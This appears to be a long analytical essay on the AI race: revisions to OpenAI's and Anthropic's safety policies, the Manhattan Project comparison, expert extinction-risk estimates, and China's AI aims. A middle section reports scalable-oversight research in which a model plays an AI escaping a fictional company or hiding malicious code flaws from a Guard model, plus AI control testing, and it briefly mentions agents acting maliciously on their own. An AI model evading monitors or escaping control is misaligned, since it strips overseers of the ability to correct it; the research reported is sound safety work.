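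In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

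The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but a company can be more protective than a reckless rival without being very protective. Their strictness must therefore come mainly from the requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully.

By the next month, Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without proper ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy still included the promise to pause training, but Anthropic had now accepted the kind of reasoning it had rejected in 2023.

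This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so if one company offers such help to everyone, a second company's refusal may not prevent much. But each company adds its own risk that an AI system will escape its developer's control. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of such a disaster. Together they run a risk of nearly 10%, yet each can truthfully say that it adds less than 2 percentage points. If each relaxes its safeguards because its own share is small, the total can become very large.

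Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It had previously promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The general promise to pause was gone. In its place, Anthropic made three promises that depend on its competitors:

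| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
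| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could produce two years' worth of recent AI progress in one year. The table leaves out the situation that people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic made no promise to delay in that case. In April, it added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover, and those words were still there in July. The addition is an improvement, but Anthropic described it as mostly a clarification.

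The new policy also adds some requirements. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some cases. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must both approve. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

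### Do the promises still mean anything?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also expected that it couldn't achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a study by the research organization RAND, which found that nobody can yet protect a model from theft by the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions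 to avoid slowing development*.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change by someone involved in it, says that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2025 version does include that warning. The closest thing in the 2023 version seems to be an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a very different situation from facing an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards.

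In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

These complaints stem from a problem with the argument itself. Anthropic's case for being at the frontier was that a careful company would take precautions that others would skip. Its case for the new policy was that it can't promise the most demanding precautions unless others take them too. Both could be right, but together they make the careful company much less different from its rivals. It contributes the precautions it can take while keeping up with them, and any influence it has on them. The argument justified joining the race on the grounds that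 the company would take precautions even when they became demanding, and the same argument now excuses it from doing so.

The affordable precautions still have some value. Anthropic kept its classifiers, even though they are expensive enough that a careless company might not bother with them. It is also arguably better to admit in advance that a promise is unrealistic than to break it under pressure. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while reckless rivals went on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before anyone could find out whether keeping it would have led others to stop too.

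If every frontier company adopted Anthropic's current policy, the outcome would depend on how careful the others already were, as in the stag hunt. If all of them were careful, each would have to stay careful, and the arrangement might last. If none were, no company would have to become careful first unless it had a clear lead. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, had required it to go first.

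## How far does the comparison between the bomb and AI hold?

Altman called his 2015 idea for an AI laboratory "a Manhattan Project for AI", and the US government made the same comparison ten years later. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026). That November, the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones, Ferguson (2025) argued that keeping democracies ahead justified mobilizing government and industry on that scale.

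Critics of the AI race use the same history as a warning. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from it that scientists have a lot of influence over what gets built, and so a lot of responsibility. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) describes Silicon Valley experts who expect AI to take off within a couple of years. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) recall the fear that the Trinity test would ignite the air, and name a measure of AI risk after Arthur Compton.

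One group wants more speed and the other more caution, so they need different parts of the comparison to be true.

### Who owns it, and what it is for

In the 1940s, the government owned the bomb project and companies such as DuPont worked for it as contractors. The order that launched the Genesis Mission relies on existing agency budgets and on partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* An article in the South China Morning Post argues that with the mission, America has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant". "Tenant" goes too far, because the government can still restrict these companies. On June 12, 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

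The historian Adam Tooze thinks money is the main difference. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are driving today's dangerous technologies. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Tooze is right that the Manhattan Project, unlike AI companies, had no shareholders. But this difference makes the bomb's history more worrying for AI, because the project continued after Germany surrendered even without shareholders to satisfy. Tooze also contrasts AI companies with "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls", a more flattering description than Rotblat's memories of why his colleagues stayed.

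Investors fund AI because people will pay to use it, whereas nobody could sell an atomic bomb to the public. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses this difference to dispute Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will take over AI development. If AGI were a single "oracle and army", governments would fight to keep it from everyone else. But if it is more like "intelligence on tap", which thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry.

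The bomb project had a clear goal, which it reached with the first nuclear test on July 16, 1945. AI companies release one improved model after another, and a lead of a few months in a general-purpose technology may be worth little. Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Someone who compares AI to the bomb because "whoever gets it first wins" is therefore assuming that recursive self-improvement will have this effect, which the bomb's history can't confirm.

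### Making it, copying it and controlling it

Both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs that governments can look for and restrict. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which only huge factories could make in the 1940s. Frontier AI needs a lot of electricity and vast numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. But as algorithms improve, developers should need fewer chips to reach the same AI capability, whereas better design can reduce the plutonium in a bomb only so far.

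AI is also easier to copy. The Soviet Union had the design of the Nagasaki bomb and still needed four years after Hiroshima to test its own, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Anyone who stole a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. This weakens the case for racing, since a country may pay for a lead and then lose it when someone steals the weights.

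The bomb's makers worked in secret, whereas AI companies let the public use many of their best models. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. But the newest AI models are often still secret, and the Manhattan Project was less closed than its admirers suggest. The National Interest (2025) argues that the project grew out of decades of government-funded basic science and openness among allies, especially with Britain. Officials who cite it as a model for a three-year sprint leave out most of the work that made it possible.

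Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of frontier AI companies, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. In her account, the harm comes after the release, when people use the model to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. She thinks the analogy is useful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

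Unlike a bomb, an AI system might have goals. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Scribner also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, but it might not work at all on a superintelligence.

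Atmospheric ignition is a closer parallel to this kind of danger than Hiroshima is, because it too would have been an accident that killed everyone, no matter whose device caused it.

### What carries over

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and wants to give the government time to deal with AI's dangers. Tooze objects that historical analogies are comforting, because people who compare AI to the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it. They also talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

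This is a fair criticism of the Genesis Mission, but it applies less to people who use the bomb's whole history, which should not reassure anyone. The bomb's makers raced against Germany, which had already dropped out, found new reasons to continue when it surrendered, and helped to start a second race with the Soviet Union.

The best argument for the comparison is that the builders had similar reasons. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for why scientists built something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found their answers "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. Most differences between plutonium and software don't affect this similarity. In both cases, people who couldn't see what their rivals were doing had reason to assume the worst, and a small group took a risk on behalf of everyone else.

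Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, it is extremely likely that someone will build it. One precedent can't support so strong a conclusion. The German physicists also knew about fission, but their government decided that a bomb would take too long. Rhodes's book can show how people persuade themselves to build a dangerous technology, but learning how often they succeed would also require studying the projects that governments abandoned.

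### From a calculation to a survey

Before Trinity, the physicists could ask a narrow question, whether a nuclear reaction in the air would produce energy faster than it lost it. They could overestimate every danger and still find that the reaction would not sustain itself. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, because the risk depends on what a future system will be able to do, what goals it will have and how its developers will respond. People therefore rely on expert opinion to estimate it.

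The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

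| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. This matters for the net-effect premise, since a company that speeds everybody up would be moving the world toward the right-hand column. (The rapid scenario also has much more capable AI, so the gap isn't purely an effect of speed.)

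*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The result does not show how likely they think a disaster is.

Other surveys give different numbers, partly because their questions differ. In 2023, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

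In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction.

Company leaders and researchers have also given personal estimates. Scribner collected some in September 2026, and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, listed others:

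| Person | Estimate | Of what | Time frame or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None given | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (August 2026) | 10–20% | "Doom" | None given | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | Klainerman |
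| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

Others describe the risk without giving a number. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

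Averaging these figures would be a mistake. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control that people survive. Williams gave 70% on the assumption that nobody intervenes, whereas someone who gives a lower number may already be allowing for regulation. Hinton said that anybody who gives such an estimate, himself included, "is really just making a wild guess".

We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. We have no such record for forecasts of human extinction. If humanity survives to 2036, Hubinger's estimate could have been right or far too high. The estimates still reflect the judgment of people who know the technology, and it is alarming that so many of them give numbers this large. But the estimates have no known margin of error.

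Agreement among estimates of existential risk from AI doesn't make them measurements. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 AI models' answers to the 2023 survey question. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models had probably learned from many of the same texts, so their answers are closer to a single estimate than to 241 independent ones.

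A guess can also seem more reliable than it is when other people build on it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI takes off at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses that figure in a model of pacing, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses it as the main input to a model of racing. In the second model, racing carries a 75% risk, and a common rule for developers cuts it to 5.8%. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the rule cuts it to 3.8%. The rule reduces the risk in both cases, but by 21 percentage points in the second case compared with 69 in the first.

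### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, wanted something closer to an engineering estimate. They define the Compton constant as the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligence. They proposed a method for estimating it and tried the method on simple games, but didn't calculate the constant itself. They suggested that more realistic tests might one day give a usable number.

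Their method is for scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They treat it as a contest between a trusted Guard and a usually more capable "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. Language models played both roles, and each got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

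1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

To predict the results of contests between models they hadn't tested, they also needed to know how skill at each game depends on general ability. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, that its skill then rises linearly with ability, and that beyond some point extra ability stops helping.

A developer could also use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the superintelligence. Every check has to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

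Suppose the Guard's task is easier by enough to offset a 400-point disadvantage in general ability, and that both sides' skill rises point for point with ability. A single Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it then has a 50% chance of success. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52% of the time because there are more chances to fail. If the Guard's task is no easier than the Houdini's, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

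Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best chain would succeed at oversight if the target were 400 points more capable than the first Guard. The estimate was lowest, at 9.4%, for Wargames, in which a model playing an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while another model tries to stop it. It was 10.0% when the Guard had to find malicious flaws hidden in computer code, and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. The highest estimate was 51.7%, in a game where the Guard judged a debate, but guessing at random would succeed 50% of the time.

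The Wargames results don't show that the Compton constant is about 90%, because the models were following instructions to deceive, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The results may also partly reflect the tendencies of a third model, which narrated the games and decided who had won. In 12% of the transcripts, it introduced the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

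The estimates also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check for superintelligence. The researchers extended the straight lines beyond the models they had tested. They multiplied the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, although a flaw that one overseer missed might be in the next overseer too. They measured general ability by how people rated chatbots' answers, which may be a poor guide to a system's ability to escape. The results also depend on the 400-point gap, since a larger gap generally lowers the chance of success.

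Frontier AI companies may not be using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of one doing so.

The story behind the name "Compton constant" is also doubtful. Engels and colleagues, who call it apocryphal, say that Compton's group estimated the risk of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. That limit is ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

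### Could a number stop anyone?

Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, at least in Buck's account, and other industries have such limits too. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. A government could easily set a limit for AI, but it would be hard to show that a particular system meets it.

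A rough estimate is enough to show that a system's risk exceeds Compton's limit. A 10% risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times the limit, so it would still be far too high if the experts had overestimated it a thousandfold. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more and calls it "ridiculously high". But showing that a system is safe enough to meet the limit takes more than a rough estimate. Even if LeCun is right that the danger is small, he still needs an argument that would convince someone who doesn't share his intuition.

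Research on AI control comes closest to the wartime physicists' method. Researchers assume that a model is trying to defeat their safeguards, rather than estimating how likely it is to be hostile, and test whether the safeguards would hold. The physicists similarly assumed that nitrogen reacts as readily as possible. Researchers have sketched how a company might use such tests to argue that a powerful model is safe enough to deploy, but *Comprehension Audits* reports that nobody has yet made such a case successfully. It would also be harder to make than the case that a bomb wouldn't ignite the air, because a model could look for mistakes in the argument.

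AI companies will also face a risk like Trinity's more than once, because they repeatedly train and release new models, each of which could be dangerous in a new way. Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after t years as (1 − p)^t, where p is the chance of permanently losing control each year. If p is 10%, the chance of still being in control falls below half in less than seven years. If p is 1%, this takes about 69 years. A limit that sounds strict for one model could therefore allow a very large risk over time.

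The race-dynamics argument also changes what people compare the risk with. Compton's limit was supposed to hold even if keeping to it meant the Nazis won. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway asks whether its own risk is lower than theirs. By that standard, a 20% risk is acceptable if the rival's would be 30%. The company might use a better estimate of the Compton constant only to work out how far ahead of the rival it needs to stay.

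## Is China racing for superintelligence, and what would the winner gain?

When American officials say their country must not slow down, they usually have China in mind as the rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a Breitbart event in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). In June, he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, Senator Jim Banks and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worried publicly that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, 2026).

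In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. The conclusion that America can't slow down depends on a claim about what China wants, and Thompson writes that people in the AI industry often make this claim right after telling him they are not China experts. It also depends on how much a country would lose by coming second.

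### The case for staying ahead

During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more of them. In a September 17 Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that AI is different because better AI builds better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who says AI can improve so quickly that once a country has fallen behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Anduril makes AI-driven weapons, so Brose would benefit from an arms race, though his claim could still be right.

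Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case more fully in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He and others have worried that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Nuclear weapons would then no longer protect the country that was behind in AI.

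Aschenbrenner also presented racing as the careful option. He argued that only a country with a comfortable lead could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength or, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment at the most dangerous moment.

Who wins matters so much in this argument because the result might be permanent. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use it to cement authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI could do those jobs, a dictator would have much less to fear from disloyalty. People who take this seriously can admit that racing is dangerous and still think losing would be worse.

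### Does China want superintelligence?

Beall (2025) told a US House committee that America and China are in two races. One is for commercial dominance, which brings economic, military and political influence, and the other is for superintelligence. China is plainly in the commercial race, but the case for racing to superintelligence depends on China being in the second race too.

Chinese officials have made statements that sound as if China is racing for superintelligence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Local governments have run AGI projects since 2020. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes another policy text that encourages researchers to explore ways of developing AGI. Jamestown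 thinks China wants both to spread AI through its economy and to reach AGI without depending on foreigners, and that each goal helps the other. It disputes the common view that Beijing cares only about practical applications.

The clearest evidence about a company is a leaked record of a meeting that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, held with investors in May 2026. The record circulated in July. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), but an institution that had invested in the company told Li and Wen (2026), of China's *National Business Daily*, that it was genuine.

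Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what leads to AGI, and that its products are by-products. He said the company makes less money than it could because this improves its chances of getting there. His plan is for recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to learn continually from experience, as people do, and then to develop its own next version, according to the technology desk of Phoenix, a Chinese news site (2026). In a collection of his remarks by the Chinese outlet *elsewhere* (2026), he says the next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek's own developers, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

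DeepSeek may not be unusual in aiming for AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the Chinese company Moonshot also says its goal is AGI, and that other companies talk about self-improving AI in their earnings calls. He called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, makes the main case against the claim that China is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in what was publicly known about its investments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, governments would spend far more on frontier AI, researchers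 wouldn't move so freely between countries, and companies wouldn't let anyone download their best models.

Liang's remarks weaken the first half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, because at least one leading Chinese company wants AI that builds better AI. But Liang also said that DeepSeek would release even its strongest model for anyone to use. He would be unlikely to give the technology to a rival country if he thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world.

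The Chinese government seems to see AI mainly as a way to improve everything else. Its biggest recent AI policy is "AI+", which means AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that AI is now the technology China's leaders care about most, but that, unlike Americans, they don't judge each new development by whether AGI is close. DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest Five-Year Plan describes efforts to get more businesses to use cloud computing. About 28% do in China, compared with 60% in the United States. The plan also tries to stop local officials from spending money on data centers that nobody needs. These measures don't look like a crash program to build AGI, although bringing data centers under central control could help the government start one later.

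Even the word "AGI" can mislead. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, calls it a business buzzword in China and describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Chinese researchers who use the term seriously tend to imagine AI becoming generally intelligent slowly, by working in the physical world through robots, while Americans more often imagine sudden, very rapid progress in software. Qian notes that each country's vision fits its existing strengths and limits, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips.

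The government's stated fears are different too. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, he worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could disturb social stability, then about cyberattacks, and didn't mention human extinction. This is evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence, but it is not entirely reassuring. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it, and also little reason to sign an agreement not to build it. (By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to ignore.)

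American companies have promoted the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat that benefited them.

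On the available evidence, some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their government wants China to be strong in AI and is happy to support them. Lin (2026) reported in a Hangzhou newspaper that China's state AI fund was among the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But there is no public sign that Beijing is racing toward superintelligence to dominate the world. Beijing could start racing without outsiders noticing, and it would have good reason to if it believed the United States was doing so.

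### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap differ, partly because people measure different things. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that people used to put China about seven months behind at the frontier, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Liang said China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three. But he was speaking to potential funders, so he had a reason to stress what he could do with more money.

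Anthropic and Liang agree more about the cause. Anthropic describes a substantial American lead in computing power but says Chinese companies are not far behind in the intelligence of their models. Liang said China has plenty of talent but lacks resources. He had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power. He said Chinese chips worked well enough, but factories couldn't make enough of them.

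Funding points to the same conclusion. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June, including some 20 billion yuan from Liang. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion this year on data centers, chips and computing power, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026). One company's fundraising isn't directly comparable to a whole industry's spending, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

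Chinese companies have found a cheaper way to keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China works hard to catch up in chips while relying on its strength in using AI, since it already beats America at most kinds of advanced manufacturing. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies also expect to borrow American companies' solutions to alignment and security problems.

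Some Americans accuse Chinese companies of taking much more than that. According to the Washington Examiner, Mahmood says Chinese actors have pilfered American breakthroughs through methods that include distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. An article in The Free Press argues that China is treating AI as it has treated other industries, by stealing intellectual property, subsidizing its own companies and then flooding global markets. In remarks collected by *elsewhere*, Liang gives a different explanation of how DeepSeek keeps up, though both could be true. He says it designs models that need less computing power so that it can train bigger ones on the chips it has.

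Copying on a large scale would undermine part of the argument for hurrying. If Chinese companies advance largely by copying American models, they will advance more slowly when American companies do. Slowing down would then shrink the American lead less than it seems to, at least at first, and speeding up would extend it less, because the copies would improve along with the originals. This holds only while Chinese companies are following American ones. During a long American pause, they would run out of advances to copy and would then have to decide for themselves whether to go on.

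### What would first place be worth?

Advocates of racing usually expect the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A lead in AI would have to meet several conditions to bring one:

1. It must grow large enough to matter.
2. It must last, so rivals can't steal the technology or destroy it in time.
3. The leader must be able to turn better AI into military power.
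4. The leader must stay in control of its own AI.
5. The leader must be willing to use its power before the lead runs out.

Brose's claim that lost leads are unrecoverable concerns the size of the lead, and some simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose that two countries improve their AI in exactly the same way, but one is six months behind. If the capability of their AI doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and better AI is building better AI without the gap growing. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower begins at a level of 1 when the leader has already been going for six months:

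| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The leader pulls away spectacularly. But the follower is still only six months behind on the calendar, and unless something stops it, it will have the leader's present system six months later. Progress this fast must eventually hit some limit, and then the follower will catch up. So self-improvement could give the leader a huge advantage for a short time, but it makes the lead permanent only if the leader uses that time to stop its rival. (If the leader also has many more chips, its progress may be faster throughout, and then the gap in time will grow as well.)

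Nobody knows whether AI progress will accelerate like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it. Better algorithms might make up for that, unless they become harder to find too.

A country can also lose its lead in AI if rivals steal its companies' models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 could protect its models from the most determined operations of a powerful state. They put AI companies at around level 2 or 3, and think that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months. Thieves would still need the chips and the skill to run and improve the stolen models, so China's shortage of chips gives America some protection.

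Even a lasting lead might not win wars. For many important technologies, coming first doesn't bring dominance. Karl Benz, a German, built the first practical car, but American companies were soon making most of the world's cars, and Germany's head start did not let it dominate anyone. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, doubt that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance, because militaries have been slow to gain an advantage from earlier general-purpose technologies. They think military strength depends more on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Those have to be manufactured, and manufacturing is China's strength. McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, likewise thinks that using AI widely matters much more than having the most powerful model.

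Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. Sheehan says that nuclear security experts find it hard to believe that superintelligence could disable a country's arsenal. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, write that superintelligence would have powers people have usually ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare speculating about what it could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on Fearon's countermeasures, or on any plan that assumes the winner will know how to use such a machine.

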